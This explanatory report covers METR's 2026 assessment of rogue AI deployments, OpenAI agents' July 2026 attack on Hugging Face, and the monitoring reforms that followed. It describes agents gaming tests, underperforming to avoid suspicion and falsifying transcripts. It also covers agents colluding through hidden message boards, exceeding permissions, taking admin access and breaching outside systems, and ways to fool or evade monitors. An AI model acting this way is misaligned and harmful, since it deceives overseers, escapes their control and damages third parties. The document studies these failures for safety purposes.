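David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic, tested strategic judgment more directly. He collected 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting round the company's monitoring, and the best internal Anthropic models were barely better than chance at telling them apart. Coming up with an effective strategy is presumably harder than recognising one. When agents tried to hide sabotage, they disguised commands in ways that made them more conspicuous, or gave explanations that didn't hold together.

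METR noticed that agents were weaker wherever they couldn't improve through many small attempts with quick feedback. An agent optimising a program can try a hundred versions and keep the fastest, but an agent hiding from investigators can't experiment like this because one failed attempt may expose it. However, companies are trying hard to give their agents better strategic judgment, since it would also make them more useful in ordinary research.

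### Why the agents might misbehave

Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an article in an advocacy newsletter, reports that the agents cheated in 16% of the runs that appeared to succeed on METR's longest tasks. METR described this rate as a minimum.

How often agents cheat depends heavily on how difficult the task is. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. Companies generally report lower rates because they also test on easier tasks, but OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, up from 7% for its predecessor. Difficult research is therefore likely to produce more cheating than routine coding.

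Some of the cheating was elaborate. One agent had to make a program run faster but disabled the timer instead. Another had to recreate a program but secretly ran the original in the background to produce the answers. A third had seen the correct answer to its problem and submitted a less precise one so that a person wouldn't get suspicious. This supports Cotra's prediction that models would think explicitly about how people judge their work.

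METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. METR scored each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task, and for deception. In 25 cases the agent showed both, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR took 18 cases from its own tests and 24 from public documents, and companies in the assessment shared 2 anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misaligned behaviour.

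The list shows what agents sometimes do, but not how often they do it. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and kept the most interesting ones after a quick review. It sorted the incidents into four severity levels by how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent, then used Claude Opus 4.7 to score them within each level. Seven of the incidents involved Opus 4.7 itself, so its scores deserve some caution.

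No agent in the 44 cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its transcript or other logs. METR therefore concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases. However, if an agent had successfully erased its logs, its case would have been much less likely to make the list. METR acknowledged that it couldn't rule out far more severe incidents that companies had missed or not reported.

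METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. The likeliest motive for a rogue deployment was to finish a hard task, since agents usually have limited computing power and might take more than their share to complete the work. In one case, Opus 4.6 was supposed to use an older model through a particular account, but the account had run out of credit. Opus 4.6 noted that the grader checked only the output, so it searched the internet for a free model and used that instead.

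An agent with this motive is less frightening than Alex, because it may stop wanting the extra computing power once its task ends. But for METR's assessment, agents only needed some reason to start a rogue deployment, and wanting to complete a task is enough.

### Whether anyone would stop them

METR's evidence on opportunity was mixed. The companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied, and an attacker could disable or fool them. At Anthropic, Rein acted as a misaligned model and found gaps in coverage and simple ways to mislead the AI monitors. Anthropic fixed one gap within a day. Rein suspected that agents could find and exploit perhaps 5 to 20 other basic flaws.

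Rein had a great advantage over an AI agent because no monitor could read his thoughts. METR judged that Anthropic's monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had read his notes. The models of early 2026 had to reason in writing to do hard tasks, so an agent would have had to write its plan where a monitor could read it. METR concluded that those models would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors.

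This conclusion depends on models continuing to reason in readable language. METR tested models without written reasoning on four benchmarks, but it also relied on what the companies told it. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) reports that all four companies said they didn't use designs that let a model do its extended thinking in internal numbers instead of words. They also said they hadn't deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible. Such training could produce reasoning that reads well but doesn't reflect how the model reached its decision.

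The monitors might also collude with the agents, as Karnofsky feared, since AI companies mostly use their own models for both. Wiblin describes one defence, in which the company mixes invented examples of misbehaviour into the monitor's work and checks that it reports them. The companies weren't doing this at scale because they mostly didn't consider collusion a problem yet. The defence would fail if the monitor could tell the invented examples from real ones.

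### Small and robust deployments

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. It judged that the agents couldn't hide a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or keep one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

A small deployment is very small compared with the 2022 scenario. An agent could take roughly as much computing power as the employee running it could access, use it to start other agents, and escape casual notice. At Anthropic, that much computing power might have been enough to run about one copy of a frontier model.

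A robust deployment takes many more steps. The agent would have to keep its credentials working, start backup copies on other machines, and communicate with them without leaving suspicious traces. If someone investigated, the transcripts, billing records and network logs would all have to fit the same false story. Rein didn't think Anthropic's monitoring was very likely to catch any particular rogue action, but he expected it to catch a misaligned model within days, or weeks at most.

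Those two estimates are consistent because small chances of detection add up over many acts, as in Karnofsky's random audits. But if an agent found a reliable way to mislead the monitor, all of those chances would fall at once, which is why Rein called this weakness a "single point of failure".

An agent might have planted flaws in the company's software before it was caught, to make later sabotage easier. Rein expected staff to then find and reverse most of these flaws. The incident would count as reversible, provided staff found every flaw that mattered.

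The verdict also assumes that the company would make removing the agent a high priority. An agent that couldn't survive that effort might survive a half-hearted one, and a company racing its competitors may not want to interrupt its research over a few unexplained cloud charges.

### Harm without a rogue deployment

METR's verdict applies only to rogue deployments, and agents could weaken human control without starting one. Agents that people started themselves could follow six of the eight pathways in Anthropic's February report, such as doing safety research badly. In those cases, the company would have no hidden agents to find and no reason to shut anything down.

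This slower kind of harm doesn't require agents to survive an investigation if their work looks good enough that nobody orders one, and the cheating cases show that they can sometimes make bad work look good. Poor strategic judgment would make a deliberate sabotage campaign difficult, and METR found no sign that agents had long-term aims that would motivate one. But if many agents faked safety results just to finish their tasks, the company's understanding of its own models could gradually become less accurate.

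People might also lose control by handing it to agents. As agents become more reliable, a company may let them approve code, choose experiments and set permissions, with each step following sensibly from the last. None of these agents would count as a rogue deployment, because people would have knowingly approved them all. METR's finding that agents couldn't defend a rogue deployment in March 2026 therefore gives little reassurance about a company that no longer supervises the agents it has authorised.

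### What the four companies disclosed

METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so there is little public evidence for comparing them. Secure AI Now reports that agents often had permissions comparable to those of human employees, and that METR knew of no company with strict requirements for human oversight of agents' actions. Google told METR that its staff used AI assistance in almost all work that involved writing code. Anthropic and OpenAI described their use more vaguely.

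The companies seem to differ more in how they protect their model weights, although this comes from 80,000 Hours rather than METR. As of May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to the weights, so an agent that had inherited one employee's permissions would still have needed a second approval. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule but may not have introduced it yet, and Wiblin knew of no such protection at Meta.

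Anthropic let METR test its monitoring from the inside, an exercise one of its own staff had proposed separately from the risk assessment. OpenAI allowed a similar three-week test later in the year. METR's list of publications through November includes no such test at Google or Meta, so outsiders know less about whether those companies' monitoring would withstand an attack.

Disclosure of incidents was even more uneven. Of the 24 public incidents in METR's catalogue, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, 3 came from an OpenAI blog post, and none came from Google or Meta. These counts mostly reflect how much detail each company publishes. They are a poor guide to whose agents misbehave most, because a company that discloses little can look safer than it is.

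### Criticism and plans for a second report

A commenter on METR's summary argued that METR needs its relationship with the companies more than the companies need its evaluation. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but it can't buy access to a model that a company doesn't want to share. Secure AI Now wants Congress to require what METR had to ask for, including assessments that companies can't quietly leave.

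Cotra's own criticism was that METR had to justify each question in advance by its connection to misalignment, so it could ask about dangers it already suspected but had little chance of discovering others. It couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff checked the answers, and for months only a small group within METR could discuss all the evidence. When the group could finally talk to more people, those people raised considerations the group hadn't thought of.

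In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argued that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views and judge the investigators' work. The Frontier Risk Report only partly meets this standard. It gives many examples, but the companies removed some details that supported its main claims.

METR tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026. Its home page on 5 December showed no second Frontier Risk Report, though it didn't show the first one either. Since the spring, METR has published several investigations of single companies, including its heavily redacted study of research speed at Anthropic. These are more detailed in places, but they don't reassess rogue deployments across the industry.

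The evidence on means is now the most out of date. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. METR had warned in May that it expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the coming months. By October, it was also urging companies to treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems were starting to hide evidence of their actions.

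## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

Seven weeks after METR published its Frontier Risk Report, a large group of OpenAI's agents began cooperating without permission and then broke into another company's systems. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test their hacking abilities and meant to keep each one isolated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to exchange messages. About 700 of those took part in the attack on Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models and datasets.

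The agents were being evaluated rather than doing OpenAI's research, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what they could do. But the agents ran on infrastructure that OpenAI also used for training, and they eventually gained administrator access to part of it.

### Earlier episodes from May to July

The behaviour first appeared in training. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes a training task of 8 May that required an agent to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive. The agent had no internet access, so it couldn't do the task as intended. It kept going and tried, unsuccessfully, to reach the internet through Artifactory, an internal store of software packages and one of the few tools it had.

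Four days later, another agent needed a missing protein database file. It reasoned that agents elsewhere might have the file and left a note in the package store asking them to upload it. By 13 May, other agents had found such notes and were adding their own, using the store as a message board. OpenAI had given the agents shared credentials for the store, so they could do this without hacking anything.

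On 26 May, agents used the store to reach the internet, partly by using information from the board. Around that time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and noticed the forbidden internet access. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the store. A security tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation whose agents were using the store as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

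The agents' heavy use of the store crashed it late on 4 July. OpenAI then discovered the break-in, took the store offline and built a new one, which incidentally erased the board. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response didn't yet know that the board existed or why it mattered. But OpenAI's staff had seen the board in late May and again on 27 June, so the company's main problem was that nobody acted on it.

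### Impossible tasks and a new message board

The evaluation, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks. Each gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a piece of secret data, called a flag. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible because the flaw can't be used this way. These tasks were included unintentionally, as it can be hard to tell in advance whether a flaw is exploitable.

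None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the tasks, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the new message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up. It had allowed some of them to reason for far longer than its public products do, and agents that worked longer were more likely to join the board.

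About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and part of the training took place while the earlier message board existed. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that OpenAI ran without its usual safeguards against hacking.

On the evening of 8 July, one agent concluded after several hours that its task was impossible, because the program discarded the output of the flaw the agent was supposed to exploit. It had noticed that other agents shared the package store, so it started a message board there by leaving a message asking for ideas. Some agents had started a different board about five hours earlier, but the new one soon became much more popular. "We've found other agents!" one agent wrote in its reasoning. Within three hours,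 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the new board.

### Days of work to fool a scorer

Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks. However, some agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. The agents spent the next few days trying to fool this scorer, which OpenAI's version of the evaluation didn't have.

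The agents described an agent as "poisoned" once it had seen its flag by illegitimate means, because they expected the scorer to find this in its transcript and disqualify it. Until the attack on Hugging Face began, most of the work on the board went into trying to get around this problem by replacing the programs they had to hack with easier versions, falsifying their transcripts, or interfering with the grading. By 13 July, Wijk and colleagues had seen no general method succeed.

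About ten hours after the board began, an agent with the same task as the board's founder, and a much larger budget for it, joined. The founder handed over its notes, and the new agent became the main coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and many recipients delegated parts of their work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator.

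The agents also invented rules for working together. An agent could claim a job, place a hold on shared equipment or veto a plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 began to sign messages cryptographically so others could check who had sent them. The agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July.

Much of this coordination was poor. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and then went ahead. Others overwrote shared files or ignored requests to pause. The investigators couldn't tell how much the cooperation helped overall and how much it distracted the agents, though an agent working alone could not have run some of the experiments.

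Anthropic had expected that copies of Claude Opus 4.6 would struggle to coordinate in plain text without being noticed. OpenAI's agents wrote their plans in text, often in shorthand, but for several days nobody who might have stopped them read those plans.

### Why some agents risked their own tasks

Some experiments could ruin the chances of the agent that ran them. An agent might deliberately break the program it was supposed to hack so that others could see how the system responded. Or it might arrange for information about the scorer to reach the board after it had submitted its answer and stopped running, when it could no longer benefit.

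The coordinator assigned some agents to recruit volunteers, mainly among those whose budgets had nearly run out. One recruit still had a very large budget and worried about throwing away its chance of success. After others urged it on, it reasoned that its chance was probably close to zero anyway and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." Another agent promised to run an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter replied that the result would save hundreds of agents and asked it to honour its commitment. The agent decided to run the experiment, but the investigators couldn't confirm that it did.

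Several volunteers described their behaviour as altruistic, but many believed they were already poisoned and had little to lose. The agent that first proposed gathering information from the scorer in this way cancelled its attempt minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its task too high. Still, agents often shared discoveries that didn't help them, and the investigators noticed none that used others' work without contributing.

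OpenAI traces this cooperation to training that rewards agents for working in teams with an official communication tool. It thinks some agents generalised from this to working with any agent they could reach. OpenAI reviewed one training run behind the research model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant while serious cases rose sharply.

It may also have helped that the agents were copies of the same or similar models. They often understood very terse messages at once, and the investigators thought this might be because the agents shared so much context. Although each agent wanted a high score, they mostly cooperated instead of competing, probably because they all thought they faced the same scorer and that one good cheat would work for all of them.

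### The attack of 9 to 13 July

On 9 July, the founder of the board found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that it thought might be useful, and it asked the others for help getting in. The same day, agents took control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, and later used it as a base. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the board.

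Early on 11 July, the agent that had found the credentials got a Hugging Face server to disclose private data. Hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined in. That afternoon, another agent ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers and became one of several coordinators that assigned the rest to different parts of the attack. Over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board took part. By 12 July, the agents had administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's computing clusters.

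OpenAI's agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also downloaded four private code repositories, some private data, and credentials for other services, including Hugging Face's messaging platform. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site.

Hugging Face's later reconstruction, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 recorded actions between 9 and 13 July. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the campaign lasted about four and a half days. The agents spent roughly two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems.

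The attack lost most of its force before either company shut it down. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including major coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended their runs but don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Nobody knows how much further the attack would have gone if the coordinators had kept running.

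### Detection and disclosure

After 13 July, agents turned to OpenAI's own infrastructure. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access. The earlier agents were no longer running, and the two groups had never worked together. That day, agents also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

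By then, Hugging Face had told the public about the attack in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. It blamed an autonomous system of AI agents but couldn't identify the model behind it. It had tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own machines instead.

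On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It didn't yet know that its own agents were the attackers. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to begin shutting down the evaluation. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

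OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed its role on 21 July, but its first account was short. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes pressure from others in the industry. OpenAI responded by promising a technical report but gave no date. The report came out on 26 August, the same day as the outside investigation. In a summary published with the technical report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and announced stricter isolation and monitoring of its agents.

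### What the agents wanted

In July, OpenAI said that the models were "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the evaluation and had broken into Hugging Face to get one. Its technical report also presents the attack mainly as an attempt to steal solutions. The outside investigators concluded instead that more of the agents were mainly trying to fool the scorer. They used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour, and found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 21 wanted to help their peers. The main motive seemed to be fooling the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%.

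The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, and the two motives overlap. But their account is more convincing, because the agents on the board already had a way to produce every flag, so an agent that wanted only the answer would have had no reason to continue. OpenAI's summary acknowledges that in many cases agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding the correct flag because of what they believed about the scorer.

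This resembles what Cotra called "playing the training game". However, the agents were being evaluated, not trained, so a high score wouldn't have brought them any reward. They may just have been following habits that training had strengthened, which is closer to Turner's view.

OpenAI found examples of such training. One agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it exploited a flaw in the test setup, copied the original and received a high score. Attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

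None of this suggests that the agents had a long-term plan to gain power. But 66 of the 100 agents were also interested in shared infrastructure or credentials, and many hoped that more access would somehow help the group. A narrow aim was enough to make them seek resources that would also be useful for a much more dangerous aim.

### What they wrote about right and wrong

The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and sometimes that it was unethical. The investigators found no agent that had concluded the attack was allowed. These objections rarely changed what the agents did. One agent wrote that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

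Agents also treated messages from other agents as permission. In an exchange that OpenAI describes, an agent recognised that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure without authorisation and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote that authorisation had arrived and carried on, although no person had authorised anything.

A few agents did refuse. One saw that others were breaking into Hugging Face's servers, called it "clearly unethical" and wouldn't take part. Another suggested on the board that it email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. An agent vetoed the idea because emailing a real person from a hacked system would be social engineering (manipulating someone to get access), and the agent that had proposed it complied. Such restraint is odd in the middle of a large break-in, and it suggests that the agents had kept some of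 their ethical training but applied it very unevenly.

None of the agents tried to warn a person. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six agents that considered it. Some decided it wasn't their job, and others saw no obvious way to reach anyone and didn't look for one. Some agents posted their concerns on the message board instead.

### Attempts to falsify the records

At least a fifth of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their work to make it look as though they had obtained their flags legitimately. They partly succeeded. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, the record of some action didn't match what had happened. All the falsified entries found were small, obvious tests. The investigators found no agent that had managed to rewrite earlier parts of its transcript, but they couldn't rule it out.

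OpenAI's technical report says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. This appears to conflict with the outside investigation, which found falsified entries in the transcripts that OpenAI had supplied, unless those logs are separate from the transcripts.

The agents nearly always targeted the automated scorer. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that they tried to deceive people, such as a harmless-sounding description attached to a malicious change in Hugging Face's code. The agents also showed no sign of trying to alter their written reasoning, where they discussed the tampering openly, so a monitor that read it could have caught them even when the record of their actions was false. But by July agents were working together on ways to erase evidence from their logs, which no agent in METR's earlier catalogue had done effectively.

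### The outside investigation

OpenAI invited Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, to examine how the agents had behaved. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 30 July and 16 August. They had planned a single two-day visit, and their findings would have been much weaker if they had stopped there. The roughly 285 transcripts they had by the end of the first visit turned out to contain only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. They didn't learn that agents had successfully falsified records until the third visit, after OpenAI had supplied about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search.

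To check that this larger set was nearly complete, they took 100 random messages from the board, looked for the agents that had written them, and found 99. They still couldn't run the research model themselves, because OpenAI had restricted access to it, or search OpenAI's systems directly.

The transcripts were often millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to read them. The copies made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One described the malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. The investigators didn't catch the model lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation"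 and concluded that nobody has good methods for overseeing large groups of AI agents.

OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message board in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. The agreed questions didn't cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well the safeguards had worked or how OpenAI had responded. OpenAI could redact any non-public information and allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators had to paraphrase others. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

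On LessWrong, a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* argued that nobody should consider it truly independent, because METR and Redwood depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access to future incidents. In the reader's view, OpenAI got the good publicity of an independent investigation without submitting to one. The reader praised the investigators' work and blamed OpenAI for its restrictive terms.

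The investigators had already answered part of this criticism in a footnote to their report. They acknowledged that METR's need for good relations with AI companies, and a worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. But they stood by their claims and conclusions, and said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to those conclusions.

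OpenAI's terms evidently didn't prevent unwelcome findings, since the report contradicts the company's account of the agents' motives and describes falsified records that OpenAI played down. OpenAI also had no legal duty to publish so much detail, as Platformer pointed out. The report's narrow scope is the more serious problem. Cotra, who called the attack a major warning shot in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, had no mandate to investigate why OpenAI's staff let the agents continue after seeing the message board in May and June. On that question, the public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's account.

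## OpenAI's monitoring and restrictions before and after the attack

When the July attack began, OpenAI had been monitoring nearly all of its staff's coding agents for months. Its monitoring was much weaker in the training runs and evaluations where agents learned to exchange messages and break into other systems. It introduced most of its stronger restrictions after 20 July, when it discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

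### What OpenAI monitored before July

In March 2026, OpenAI described a system that checked 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents for signs of misalignment. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most capable models at the time, and it read everything an agent had seen, written and done, including its reasoning. People reviewed the more serious cases. A month earlier, Anthropic had described a supervisor that reviewed as little as 10% of agents' actions for most employees, so OpenAI was monitoring a much larger share of everyday coding.

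The monitor found that agents too readily got round restrictions to finish tasks, but it found no real case of sabotage or scheming. This was fairly weak evidence about a patient, deceptive agent, because OpenAI had mainly compared the monitor's reports with problems that employees had noticed. The monitor also came from the same family of models as the agents, which raises Karnofsky's worry about collusion. OpenAI partly guarded against this by having several monitors, including some older models, review each session.

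According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the system reviewed sessions after they had ended. That is too late for an agent that works for days at a time. By July, OpenAI had built a more active monitor for the long-running model whose internal use it had paused over unwanted behaviour. OpenAI says this monitor follows a session as it develops, and can pause it and alert the user. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had done this and told the public, but he didn't accept it as a lasting solution if models keep trying to escape and getting better at it.

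The 99.9% figure also covered only coding agents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, acknowledges that the company had not monitored all training runs and other uses in which models had tools. It says OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and frontier RL runs, which the company considered the riskiest work. Eight days later, in its technical report on the attack, OpenAI wrote that it had concentrated on internal coding rather than research workloads.

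METR reported in October that OpenAI's monitoring in July had several gaps, and that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its RL runs when METR's test began. This is more consistent with the technical report than with the earlier post. Since August, OpenAI has required monitoring for all RL runs and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The shutdown and the two-week pause

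Before 20 July, OpenAI had treated its agents' behaviour mainly as a software problem. After the package store crashed on 4 July, staff removed the shared credential from new research workloads, blocked the routes that agents had used and restricted the requests they could make. The hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again early the next day. OpenAI was still running persistent agents that would look for routes it had not blocked.

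On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service in which models ran code during training. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used for messages. They also blocked ExploitGym from running. OpenAI then required each research workload to run in its own small virtual machine, which isolates it more strongly from the host computer, and at first denied all workloads outgoing network access.

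Shutting down the research model took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with that family of models had stopped, and OpenAI had locked down the weights. But the company later found another version from the family and shut it down on 29 July, nine days after containment began. Nobody had hidden this version, and OpenAI had made finding it a priority. METR's judgment that agents couldn't keep a rogue deployment going against a determined company is probably still right, but it depends on the company knowing which models are running.

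OpenAI also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The pause was partial, although a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that "everything was paused". According to OpenAI, some research resumed under stronger controls while other work stayed on hold. Some RL on Astra-class models continued during the pause, mostly to test the new safety and security measures. Still, the pause sharply reduced total computing for RL and delayed Astra's release by a few weeks.

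### Restrictions on one model

On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have "Critical" hacking abilities. Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has required safeguards during the development of a Critical model, whether or not the company plans to release it. Astra had taken no part in the attack on Hugging Face, so the restrictions were an unusual case of a safeguard that applied before a model had done any known harm. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first public example of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

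OpenAI moved work on Astra into more secure research environments and required monitoring whenever the model used tools. On 18 August, OpenAI still had a significant number of Astra workloads to move, and it was also holding back its largest planned RL run until it had more evidence of alignment from smaller runs.

In the week after 7 August, the computing power allocated to RL on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other classes rose by 17.2%. OpenAI says the rise offset about 85% of the fall. These figures are enough to work out the relative sizes. If Astra-class models had 100 units beforehand, they lost 59.2 units and the other classes gained

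0.85 × 59.2 ≈ 50.3 units.

Since 50.3 units was a 17.2% increase, the other classes must have started with about 293 units (50.3 ÷ 0.172), about 2.9 times as much as Astra.

| Model class | Units before | Units after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 100 | 41 | −59.2% |
| Others | 293 | 343 | +17.2% |
| Total | 393 | 384 | about −2% |

The restrictions more than halved the work on Astra but hardly reduced OpenAI's total RL computing. The comparison covers only one week, and work on Astra was already low after the July restrictions. OpenAI calls the pattern "consistent with" substitution, which isn't proof, but its researchers said they had found other uses for the chips.

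Restricting a single model may be worthwhile to contain it, but it is a poor way to slow a company down, because researchers can try out new training methods on other models and later apply what they learn to the restricted one or its successor. To give safety research time to catch up, a company would also have to limit its total computing or reserve the freed chips for safety work. OpenAI similarly wrote that debates about the pace of AI should consider where computing power goes when new controls apply to it. The July shutdown did reduce total computing, presumably because so much training depended on the same container service.

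Restrictions on a flagship model can also push work towards models with weaker protection. OpenAI applied its strictest security to Astra and to cyber workloads, so a non-cyber experiment moved from Astra to another model could face looser controls. The research model behind most of the July attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and would not have counted as Astra-class. OpenAI's new monitoring rules reduce this risk because they also apply to models at Sol's level.

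### Wider monitoring and the authority to stop

Rules OpenAI announced on 18 August require it to monitor all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. The first layer of detectors runs on every token the model produces, and OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

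Monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it covers. If agents and monitors had to share a fixed supply of chips, the agents would get 1 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 83% of it. OpenAI would lose about a sixth of its agents' computing power, a substantial loss for a company in a race.

OpenAI says that this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents had been writing openly about their plans on the message board since 8 July. However, OpenAI had already studied the attack closely when it made this claim, and a new kind of misbehaviour might be harder to recognise. The alert might also have come too late for the Modal customer, whose application the agents broke into on 9 July, nearly two days before they got their first data from Hugging Face's servers.

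An earlier alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it. On 27 June, staff followed an alert to the message board and let the evaluation continue. Under the new rule, a team should pause the work if it isn't sure whether an alarm is false, which may matter more than any improvement in the detectors. OpenAI is also developing tools to halt evaluations across the company, and a way to end them automatically if paged staff don't respond.

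In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI gave agents the standard instructions and software that Codex customers use. The agents' tendency to compromise systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its level under the lighter instructions typical of research. This measure is easy to apply and had a large effect, but instructions do not replace limits on permissions.

### A shelved model and a return to training

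OpenAI began releasing Astra around the start of September, after deciding that its safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk. On 28 September, Reuters reported that the company had dropped the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

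The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will give up a commercial release because of alignment results, even before anyone is harmed. It is weaker evidence about internal use, because shelving a release doesn't by itself prevent staff from using the model for research. METR had warned that such delays do little good unless internal deployment slows as well. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described stronger containment, including offline environments, and a return to frontier training. OpenAI had used its strongest models to test the new boundaries. This is sensible, since the models can try far more attacks than people can, but a misaligned model might not report everything it finds.

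### The outside assessors

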